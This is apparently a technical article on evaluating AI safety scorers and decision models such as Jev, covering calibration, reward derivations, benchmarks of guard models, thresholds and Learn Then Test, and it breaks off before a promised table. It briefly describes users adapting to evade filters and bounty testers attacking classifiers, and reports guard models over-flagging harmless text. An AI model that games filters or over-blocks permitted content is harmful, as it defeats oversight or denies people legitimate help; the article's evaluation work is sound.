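Decision models return probabilities without writing text. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first model sold as a decision model. TypeSafe AI calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. The user sends a text, called the state, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question, shown here with possible uses in scoring a bank chatbot's reply.

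| Type | What Jev returns | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Noul | probability that a statement is true | "The reply suggests buying, selling or holding an investment" |
| Choice | one option from a list, a probability for each option, and a confidence | which rule the reply breaks, if any |
| Score | a position on a scale with described levels, a probability for each level, and a confidence | how much money the user could lose |

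("Noul" is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes.)

Jev evaluates every question separately, and TypeSafe AI advises users to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in code. If Jev gives a 0.4 probability that a reply breaks one rule of a policy and 0.3 that it breaks another, the probability that it breaks at least one of them is between 0.4 and 0.7. It is 0.58 if the two violations are independent, but rules in one policy often overlap. An operator who needs the overall probability could ask Jev for it directly and check the answers against labels.

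Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, gives a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. He also describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Almeida founded the company, so these are its own claims. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) also found the cost to be low, making 346,009 requests for under $10. Calibration seems to depend on the task. For example, Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers with a stated probability of 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

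Jev's scores also come in steps of 0.01, and one study found no score of zero in 2.4 million answers, according to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers. If 0.1% of a generator's outputs are harmful, the lowest available score, 0.01, is ten times the base rate. An operator can't rank the outputs that share this score or read it as a probability.

A reviewer also gets no explanation. Willison (2026) points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that if Jev marks a message as spam, nothing shows which part of the message caused this. A reasoning guard at least gives the reviewer a rule to look up.

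TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", or RLCD, but has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture, so nobody outside the company can tell how much reinforcement learning contributes. Tang and Zheng describe a small third-party model trained with a similar objective. Training raised its F1 score by about eight points, but larger models with no training for the task scored higher still.

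Several open decision models rely on supervised training instead, and two combine the logarithmic and Brier scores. The form of a decision model's output may not matter much either. In one comparison that Tang and Zheng review, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write its answer had an AUROC of 0.950 based on its label probabilities. A similar model built to return probabilities directly had an AUROC of 0.972, and both had an ECE of 0.050 after rescaling. A guard model's usual "unsafe" probability is already close to what a decision model provides.

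### A reward that follows the Brier score

One open reimplementation, eve-rlcd, has a published reward, which Antunes and colleagues analyse. The model computes a probability p_a for every possible answer a, samples one answer, and receives

r_a = c_a − p_a

where c_a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer that was already nearly certain earns almost nothing for being right and loses almost 1 for being wrong.

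REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer. The average over all the answers that the model might sample is

E[r_a ∇ log p_a] = Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a

= Σ_a (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a

= −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − c_a)²

The second line follows because p_a ∇ log p_a equals ∇p_a, and the third follows from the chain rule. The sum in the third line is the Brier score over all the answers, so each update is, on average, half the negative gradient of the Brier score, and the model learns to report accurate probabilities.

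Suppose a scorer gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 and "safe" 0.3. Let z be the difference between the raw scores of the two answers, so that raising z makes "unsafe" more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.3 for "unsafe" and −0.7 for "safe". Multiplying by the rewards gives these updates to z:

| Label | If the scorer samples "unsafe" | If it samples "safe" | Average |
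|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09 | −0.3 × −0.7 = +0.21 | +0.126 |
| Harmless | −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 | 0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49 | −0.294 |

For a harmful output, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Its gradient with respect to z is −0.252. Multiplying that by −1/2 gives 0.126, which agrees with the identity.

If 70% of such outputs are harmful, the updates cancel out, since 0.7 × 0.126 = 0.3 × 0.294, and the scorer stays at 0.7. A reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise would give average updates of +0.21 for harmful outputs and −0.21 for harmless ones. The overall average would be +0.084, so the scorer would keep moving towards certainty.

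Standard GRPO would undo the effect of this reward. If there are only two possible answers, the rewards in a group take at most two values, and rescaling them by the group's mean and standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. For example, six right answers and two wrong ones get advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 whether the rewards were 0.3 and −0.3 or 1 and 0, so the scorer is again trained only to give correct verdicts.

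Dividing by the standard deviation can distort RLCR in a similar way. When all the answers in a group give the same verdict with slightly different confidences, the division makes training push confidence up after a right verdict as strongly as it pushes confidence down after a wrong one. A developer using either reward should leave out the division and check both calibration and reward during training.

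### When reinforcement learning is needed

Antunes and colleagues use the identity to argue against reinforcement learning when the correct label is known. They work at Softplan, a company whose software handles court documents. Their "narrow decision model" answers the same three types of question as Jev but serves a single organisation. Since the model computes the probability of every answer and the correct one is known from the label, the developer can calculate the gradient of the Brier score exactly. Sampling gives the same gradient on average, but with added noise. In the example above, the sampled update for a harmful output is either 0.09 or 0.21, while the exact calculation gives 0.126.

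Most moderation data is of this kind. If annotators have labelled 10,000 of the bank chatbot's replies as harmful or harmless, the developer knows what reward either verdict would have earned. A scorer that returns probabilities in one pass can learn from these labels by supervised training with a proper scoring rule.

Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer sees only the outcome of the action taken. Suppose a scorer sends each flagged output to one of five specialist teams, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons, and the team reports only whether the output belonged with it. If the fraud team sends one back, the developer knows that "fraud" was wrong but not which of the other four answers was right. The reward c_a − p_a needs only the result for the chosen team. The scorer must sometimes choose teams to which it assigns a lower probability, or the developer will never learn when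 one of them was right. These extra trials take up reviewers' time.

This advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, because learning that one is wrong shows that the other is right. A different problem arises if reviewers check only the outputs that a filter blocks. The allowed outputs then produce no reward, and reinforcement learning can't make up for that, so the operator needs people to review a random sample of the allowed outputs.

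The argument also doesn't cover scorers that reason before answering. A developer can't add up the probabilities of every possible chain of reasoning, so they need to sample chains to find out which ones lead to accurate scores. RLCR does this even when every label is known. Antunes and colleagues' argument is mathematical, and they don't report a comparison with a version of their model trained by reinforcement learning. Noisier gradients might only require extra computation, or they might lead to a worse model.

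### Temperature scaling

Many scorers need no retraining to become better calibrated. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores z_k by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty on labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the scorer less confident. If the raw score for "unsafe" is 4 higher than for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores for yes-or-no questions, so it can't make a scorer better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, or separate outputs that all score exactly 1. It also can't correct scores that are all too high, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, Antunes and colleagues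 therefore also fit a constant that shifts all the scores up or down.

They fitted a temperature for each type of question on one set of synthetic examples and tested it on another.

| Question type | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.188 | 0.033 |
| Score | 0.088 | 0.064 |
| Noul | 0.012 | 0.030 |

On Choice questions, the model was right 67.8% of the time, but its confidence averaged 86.5%. The temperature adjustment lowered that average to 69.8%. The model had learned from proper scoring rules throughout, so such training doesn't guarantee calibrated scores on new examples. The yes-or-no questions were so easy that the model was nearly always right, and the adjustment made it slightly worse on them.

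The temperature didn't transfer to other data. On a public set of short user requests with four options each, it raised the average logarithmic penalty from 0.123 to 0.232. The model answered about 96% of those requests correctly, so a temperature fitted to much harder questions probably made its confidence far too low. The same could happen to a risk scorer when an operator changes the policy, replaces the generator or starts serving a different group of users.

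Easy calibration sets cause the opposite problem. If the scorer gets every example right, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero, which would turn every score into 0 or 1. Antunes and colleagues set a lower limit on the temperature and report when the data could not determine the temperature. When they have only a few labels from the target domain, they also keep that domain's temperature close to the one from the synthetic data.

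A small number of labels can be enough if all the answers are reasonably common. Islam reduced Jev's calibration error on the banking messages by a third with a temperature fitted to 50 labels. But if 0.1% of outputs are harmful, 50 random outputs will usually contain no harmful ones, and it would take about 50,000 labels to find 50. The developer can find them with fewer labels by labeling a larger share of the high-scoring outputs, then weighting each label to correct for the oversampling. The developer still has to label some low-scoring outputs, because otherwise the fitted probabilities won't account for the harmful outputs that the scorer missed.

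## Testing a scorer before it is used

A team should first test whether the scorer ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones, because rescaling the scores can't fix a wrong ranking. It should then measure recall at false positive rates acceptable for the product, and then test calibration. The later tests repeat these measurements on less familiar and more confusing outputs.

### Ranking quality

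AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is quick to compute. A scorer fails if its AUROC is no higher than that of a simpler alternative, such as the existing filter or a general model prompted with the policy.

A high AUROC may only mean that the test set is easy. If most of the harmful test outputs are about weapons and most of the harmless ones are about cooking, a scorer that only recognises the topic will get a high AUROC. The team should therefore also compute AUROC within each topic. A scorer with an AUROC of 0.95 overall but 0.70 on answers about chemistry will often fail to distinguish a school experiment from a dangerous one.

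A related test is whether the scorer is less confident when it is wrong, which matters if the operator plans to send doubtful cases to people. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public benchmarks into one test, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless. Hu tested six general-purpose open models, four guard models and three other models for reference, all of which had to flag or pass the same items. Only BeaverTails consists entirely of prompts with responses. The other six benchmarks contain mainly prompts, posts and descriptions of actions.

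Hu then set aside the half of the items on which each general-purpose model was least confident, as if sending them to human reviewers. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, so reviewers would read half the traffic and the model would still be wrong on about a quarter of the rest.

### Recall at low false positive rates

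Suppose a team has to choose between two invented scorers. The generator produces a million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Best F1 on a balanced test set | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 30% | 70% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

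Scorer A does better than scorer B on both of the usual measures, but it reaches its best F1 at a false positive rate of 10%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day. If the reviewers can handle only 1,000 a day, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. At that rate, scorer A catches 50 harmful outputs a day and scorer B catches 500.

AUROC hides this because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Nine tenths of that range is above 10%, where hardly any product could operate. Scorer A's problem is that it gives extremely high scores to a small group of harmless outputs, perhaps news summaries that quote threats. The team can find such a group by reading the highest-scoring harmless outputs, and adding similar ones to the training data may fix the problem.

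Measuring recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes a lot of harmless text. With 1,000 harmless outputs, that rate allows one false alarm, so a single odd example determines the threshold. With 100,000, it allows 100 false alarms, and the statistical error in the rate is about 10% of its value. Because nearly all real outputs are harmless, the team can score a large random sample and label only the few hundred outputs with the highest scores. Measuring recall also requires a separate collection of harmful outputs, because the random sample will contain few of them.

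Public comparisons seldom provide these figures. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guard models on 7,232 prompts from three data sets and ranks them by average F1. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but describes the analysis as independent. The benchmark also reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, which are more informative than F1. But it reduces each model's answer to safe or unsafe, so each model has only one combination of recall and false positive rate. If one guard catches more unsafe prompts than another but also raises more false alarms, the results don't show which would catch more at the same false positive rate.

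The average also mixes F1 scores from data sets with very different base rates. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. A more basic problem for a team that wants to score outputs is that the ranking covers only the scoring of prompts, because Artificial Analysis left the space for the assistant's response empty.

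### Calibration overall and by category

The team should measure calibration for each category as well as overall, because errors in different categories can cancel out. Suppose the scorer gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.5, and half of them are about self-harm and half contain insults. If 80% of the self-harm outputs and 20% of the insulting outputs violate the policy, the scorer is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 0.3 in each category.

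The overall error can also be low for a scorer that nobody should use. The table shows Hu's results for five general-purpose models. The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for harmful and harmless items.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
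| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five models but misses more than half of the harmful items. The last two columns show the direction of each model's errors. A team shouldn't expect these values to reach zero, because a well-calibrated scorer can correctly judge an output harmful while giving it only a 70% chance of being so.

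These models are small and rather old, but newer ones also make many errors on the same items. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the reference models, flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones.

Calibration varied a lot between benchmarks. OLMo's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.039 on Aegis and 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful responses. Five of the six general-purpose models had a higher ECE on BeaverTails than their average over the seven benchmarks, which is a bad sign for scoring outputs. With only 200 items, though, ECE tends to come out too high, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error. A team needs far more labels to get separate results for ten categories than to get a single overall number.

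Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, though Llama's ECE was still 0.118. Hu concludes that an operator can get calibrated thresholds this way from a held-out set. That is true only if harm is as common in the held-out set as in real traffic, but half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful.

The base rate also affects which model looks best. Hu adds up misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each is, and finds that OLMo has the lowest total of the models when at most 5% of the content is harmful and both errors are weighted equally. At 5%, OLMo makes about 12 errors per 100 items, while a filter that flags nothing makes five. When harm is rare, a comparison should therefore always include the option of no filter and give misses a realistic weight.

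### New topics, languages and generators

A scorer may do well on the kinds of harm in its training data and badly on others. To test this, the team can leave one category out of training and measure recall on it. A large drop in recall means the scorer will probably miss new kinds of harm until someone labels examples of them.

Hu's results for guard models show what limited coverage looks like. These averages leave out one of the seven benchmarks, which tests moral judgment.

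| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of the harmful responses in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. BeaverTails would be an unfair test of ShieldGemma for an operator whose policy covers the same four types. WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance of errors, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. A team that uses public test sets should check what data each candidate was trained on and report results on overlapping sets separately.

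Safety-Flag is entirely in English. For other languages, the team needs outputs that the generator actually wrote in those languages, labelled by fluent speakers. Translated English examples are easier to get, but they leave out local slang, slurs and laws. The most useful comparison uses the same threshold for every language. If the scorer flags 1% of harmless English answers and 6% of harmless Swahili ones, Swahili users will get a much worse product, and an average over all traffic will barely show the difference.

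A scorer needs a new test when the generator changes. The new generator may write longer answers, hedge more, or put the important detail at the end, and a scorer trained on an older generator's outputs may have relied on the old style. The team can run the same prompts through both generators and have annotators label both sets of answers. If recall is much lower on the new set, or if harmless answers now score closer to the threshold, the scorer needs new training data.

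### Harmless text that resembles harm

A scorer that reacts to the word "kill" may flag a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with such words and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In Safety-Flag's sample of XSTest, Gemma-2-9B flagged 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 7% of the harmless items in a set of dialogues based on Reddit. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 28% and 6%. Both models flagged all the unsafe prompts in the XSTest sample, so their errors there come from too much caution about alarming words.

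Other false alarms occur when a text mentions a group of people. Two of Hu's models flagged a statement by someone who said that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo made the opposite mistake when it passed a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

To test a scorer on outputs, the team should build its own set of harmless answers that look harmful, such as refusals that repeat the user's request, first-aid advice, history, crime fiction and explanations of how to spot a scam. It should then weight the result by how common such answers are in the product's traffic. If they make up 2% of the traffic and the scorer flags 34% of them, they add nearly 0.7 percentage points to the false positive rate, which is most of the allowance if the product's limit is 1%. In a medical or security product, these answers may be most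 of the traffic, and a scorer that fails on them is unusable however well it does on average.

### Rewording and added context

In the last offline test, the team changes something that shouldn't matter and scores the same outputs again. It might reword the question, swap the order of the answer options or add an unrelated paragraph to the conversation. The main result is how many outputs cross the threshold, because even a small average change can flip many verdicts if scores cluster near it. Some models return slightly different scores for identical requests, so the team repeats some requests unchanged to get a baseline. The team should also read the altered cases, because context that seems harmless may change the correct label. For example, a policy may treat a threat differently if the text shows that a character in a story is speaking.

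Hu tested four models on three benchmarks, both rewording the instruction and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Rewording changed which error was more common in only one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters had even larger effects. On the benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo's false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of harmful items it missed fell from 80% to 2%. Any threshold for such a model is valid only for the exact prompt that the team tested.

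If a scorer returns probabilities, the team can also check them against the rules of probability, without labelled data. For example, the probability that an output violates the policy and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this kind of test on the decision model Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels and only one correct, and asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was wrong, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

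| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it writes out | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

Jev did best, but its error was about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. The errors were largest where Jev was unsure, averaging 0.142 when its first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that answer was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The errors therefore affect the outputs for which a threshold matters most. Suppose Jev gives a 0.72 probability that a reply breaks a rule and, when asked the opposite question, a 0.36 probability that it doesn't. The second answer implies a 0.64 probability of a violation, so with a threshold of 0.7, whether the user sees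 the reply depends on how the question is worded.

When Li and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three labels, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When they offered all three labels as options in one question, a label's probability differed from its yes-or-no probability by 0.09 on average. A team should therefore choose one form of question and set the threshold using that form. The items were about logical inference and medical research, so the size of these errors on safety questions is unknown. Repeating the test on a product's own outputs would cost very little, since Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents.

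A scorer can give consistent answers and still be useless. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 open decision models on 12,000 consistency checks, including negated, combined and reordered questions. The models' consistency scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignored the text and gave every answer the same probability scored higher, at 89.4, with an accuracy of about 40%. Consistency is therefore worth comparing only between scorers that have already passed the ranking and recall tests.

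In the same benchmark, the other questions in a request had little effect on an answer for 19 of the 21 models. The models did worst on negation. Feng asked them each question and also whether it was false that the answer was yes. The probabilities of yes to these two questions should add up to 1, but on average they came within 0.05 of 1 in only 7% of cases.

### Why offline and live results differ

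After the offline tests, a team can run the scorer on real traffic without blocking anything and have people review what it flags. Precision will usually be much lower than it was offline. OpenAI (2026) reports offline and online evaluations separately in the model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, which covers both photographs and AI-generated images.

The main reason for the difference is the base rate, which is far lower in real traffic than in a balanced test set. Real traffic also contains many kinds of harmless picture that nobody thought to put in the test set. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and if they remove the matches first, the classifier has to find only new material, which is rarer and possibly harder to recognise.

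Live tests are better than offline precision for choosing which version to launch. In an invented example, two versions of an image classifier both catch 85% of abusive images, but the older one wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless images and the newer one 0.1%. On a test set that is half abusive, their precisions are 99.8% and 99.9%, which look almost the same. On a million real uploads, of which 100 are abusive, the newer version raises 48% fewer flags, and its precision is 8%, compared with 4% for the older one.

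OpenAI's live comparison had a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on user-uploaded images the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. This is a strong reason to prefer the new classifier, because reviewers would have far fewer images to check. The two tools may still catch different abusive images, so before replacing an old scorer, a team should review the cases that only the old one caught.

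Results from other companies are hard to compare. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure counts images and covers only the highest scores, while the invideo AI figure counts decisions about users. A third partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

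Offline tests remain necessary because live tests can't measure recall unless people also review what the scorer passes. Offline tests also allow comparisons between groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Neither an overall recall figure nor the live comparison would have shown this gap. If real images resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

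### Adaptive users, expert testing and bounties

Some offline tests use deliberately difficult prompts. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and counted how often such an image would have reached the user. This happened for 1.09% of the prompts with the main new model and 1.64% with its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the prompts that didn't lead to a safe image, the safeguards stopped over 99% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI notes that these rates don't represent ordinary use, where such prompts are much less common.

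A fixed set of prompts also doesn't show how users adapt to being blocked. Users who want harmful outputs notice what the filter stops, try again and share what works. Harmful requests gradually shift towards whatever the scorer misses, and its recall falls below the benchmark figure. Repeated attempts help even users who learn nothing from them. If a scorer catches 90% of harmful outputs and a user makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. Someone who has found a weakness can use it repeatedly until the operator corrects it. A test is therefore more useful if it measures how many determined users get a harmful output, as well as the share of harmful outputs that the scorer catches.

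Expert testers, and outsiders who are paid bounties for successful attacks, adapt their attacks to the scorer. One reproducible success proves that the scorer has a gap, however good its benchmark results are. It is also useful to record how long testers take, since a gap that takes specialists weeks to find will probably be exploited less often than one that a beginner finds in an hour.

A lack of successes is much weaker evidence. The scorer may be strong, or the prize may have been too small, the rules too narrow or the testers short of the relevant expertise. Testers also concentrate on whatever looks most promising, so the share of their attempts that succeeds doesn't estimate how often the scorer will fail in use. Comparing two scorers is more reliable if the team assigns testers to them at random, with the same time and reward. Even then, there may be too few serious successes to show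 which is better, as happened with Anthropic's two classifier systems.

After the team trains the scorer on the reported attacks, rerunning them tests only whether the repair works on known cases. To find out whether it fixed the underlying weakness, the team needs new attacks, preferably from people who didn't find the original problem. The team also has to measure false alarms on the exact version and threshold that the testers attacked, because bounty testers could never get an answer past a scorer that blocked everything.

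## Setting a threshold that meets a risk limit

A scorer that has passed its tests can't block outputs until the operator picks a threshold. The operator can calculate one from how bad each kind of mistake is, which requires calibrated scores. Alternatively, the operator can set a limit on some error rate and look for a threshold that meets it. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does require labelled examples that resemble real traffic.

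### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss. Blocking the output costs (1 − p) · c_F on average, and allowing it costs p · c_M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

This is the same cut-off that a scorer learns from unequal penalties in its reward, but here the operator applies it after training.

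Suppose the bank loses £2 whenever its chatbot blocks a harmless reply, because some customers phone instead, and £40 whenever a reply with forbidden advice gets through. The bank should then block any reply whose chance of containing forbidden advice is above 2/42, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance, allowing the reply would cost £4.00 on average and blocking it £1.80, so the bank should block it. At 3%, allowing it would cost £1.20 and blocking it £1.94, so the bank should allow it.

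The threshold changes if staff can review replies. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, consider a model that either decides alone or passes the case to a person. If a review costs C_r and a wrong decision costs C_e, the model should decide alone only when its confidence is above 1 − C_r/C_e. They prove that, for a calibrated model, no other rule based only on confidence has a lower expected cost. If a review costs the bank £1 and a harmful reply costs it £40, the chatbot should send a reply unreviewed only when the reply is more than 97.5% likely to be harmless.

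Making this comparison in code is safer than describing the losses in a prompt and letting a language model choose. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives models yes-or-no decisions with exactly these two losses and reports that models without special training fail even in this simple setting.

Costs also determine whether a filter is worth using. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises about 11 false alarms for every harmful output it stops, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. The bank's ratio is 20, which justifies the filter. If the ratio were 10, the bank would be better off with no filter or with a higher threshold.

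### When the scores are not calibrated

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models on 500 generated emails, about half of them phishing. It treated a missed phishing email as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same 4.8% threshold as at the bank. One of the models, Jev, was underconfident, meaning that its probabilities stayed too far from 0 and 1. It gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

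In another task, the models assigned support tickets one of five priority levels, and the penalty per level was twice as large for setting the priority too low as for setting it too high. When Sharma and colleagues used Jev's most likely answer, the penalties totaled 1,080 units per 10,000 tickets. When they used its probabilities to pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty, the total rose to 2,300, because most of the tickets this moved to a higher level had already been right. The same rule cut the total for a weaker model, Kev-4B, from 8,980 to 5,000, because its most likely answers were wrong often enough that even poor probabilities improved on them.

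An operator can't fix this by applying the same correction to every task, because the error changes direction between tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that, on questions whose true probabilities can be calculated exactly, Jev picked the most likely answer but overstated its probability.

In Sharma and colleagues' main tests, Jev's confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as any other model's did. A scorer like this may work well with a threshold chosen from labelled examples, even if the threshold from the formula is useless.

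### Learn Then Test

Many operators would rather state a limit than put a price on harm. Suppose the limit is that at most 5% of allowed outputs may be harmful, so the false omission rate must not exceed 5%. With perfectly calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.05 would be enough, since every allowed output would have less than a 5% chance of being harmful. With real scores, the false omission rate is

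average score of the allowed outputs + average amount by which their true risk exceeds their score

If the allowed outputs have an average score of 2% but the scores underestimate the rate of harm by 7 percentage points, 9% of those outputs are harmful. This can happen even when the ECE is low, because the errors may be concentrated among the allowed outputs.

If an operator labels a sample of outputs and uses the highest threshold at which no more than 5% of the allowed ones are harmful, the true share of allowed outputs that are harmful is about as likely to be above 5% as below. This happens because the operator has tried many thresholds and picked one that only just met the limit in the sample.

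*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to choose a threshold through a series of statistical tests. It works with any scorer, however badly calibrated. Given a limit α on the false omission rate and an accepted chance δ of certifying a threshold that breaks that limit, the steps are as follows.

1. Before looking at the labels in the sample, write down a list of thresholds from the strictest to the loosest.
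2. At the first threshold, count the allowed examples, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
3. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of finding K or fewer harmful examples among N if the true rate were exactly α:

   p = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

   where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from N.
4. If p is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. If not, stop.
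5. Use the certified threshold that allows the most outputs. If there is none, keep blocking everything.

Suppose the risk limit is 5% and δ is 10%. If a threshold allows 60 examples and none are harmful, the p-value is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, which is below δ, so the threshold passes. If one of the 60 is harmful, the p-value is about 0.19 and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is under 2%.

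| Threshold | Allowed (N) | Harmful (K) | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | certified |
| 0.10 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.058 | certified |
| 0.20 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.124 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.30 | 260 | 13 | 5.0% | – | not tested |

Learn Then Test returns a threshold of 0.10. Someone going by the observed rate alone would have chosen 0.30, with no margin for error.

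The guarantee holds because the procedure stops at the first failure. To certify any threshold whose true rate is above 5%, it must pass the first such threshold on the list, which happens with a probability of at most 10%. The length of the list doesn't affect this limit. If the operator instead tested 200 thresholds in any order, the standard correction would be to divide the 10% by 200, and a threshold would then need at least 149 allowed examples, none of them harmful, to pass.

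With the fixed order, a threshold must allow at least 45 examples, none of them harmful, to meet a 5% limit. The minimum is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, which gives 230 examples for a 1% limit and 2,302 for a 0.1% limit. If one of the allowed examples is harmful, the minimum for a 5% limit rises from 45 to 77. Thresholds that allow too few examples to meet the limit should be left off the start of the list, because the procedure would stop there without accepting any threshold.

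An operator can also choose among the certified thresholds by cost. The guarantee covers all of them at once, so it still holds if the operator estimates costs from the same labelled sample used for certification and picks the threshold with the lowest estimated cost.

### How often three rules broke their limits

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) compared three ways of choosing a threshold when no person is available to review doubtful cases. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the limit, the empirical rule uses the observed rate in a labelled sample, and the third method is Learn Then Test with δ at 10%. They tried eight scorers, including Jev and a small Qwen3Guard, plus a model that ranks search results, using six data sets and six limits from 5% to 50%.

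The table shows how often the false omission rate on separate test data exceeded the limit. This covers only the settings where a rule produced a threshold and the scorer allowed at least one output. The last column shows the share of all settings in which Learn Then Test certified a threshold.

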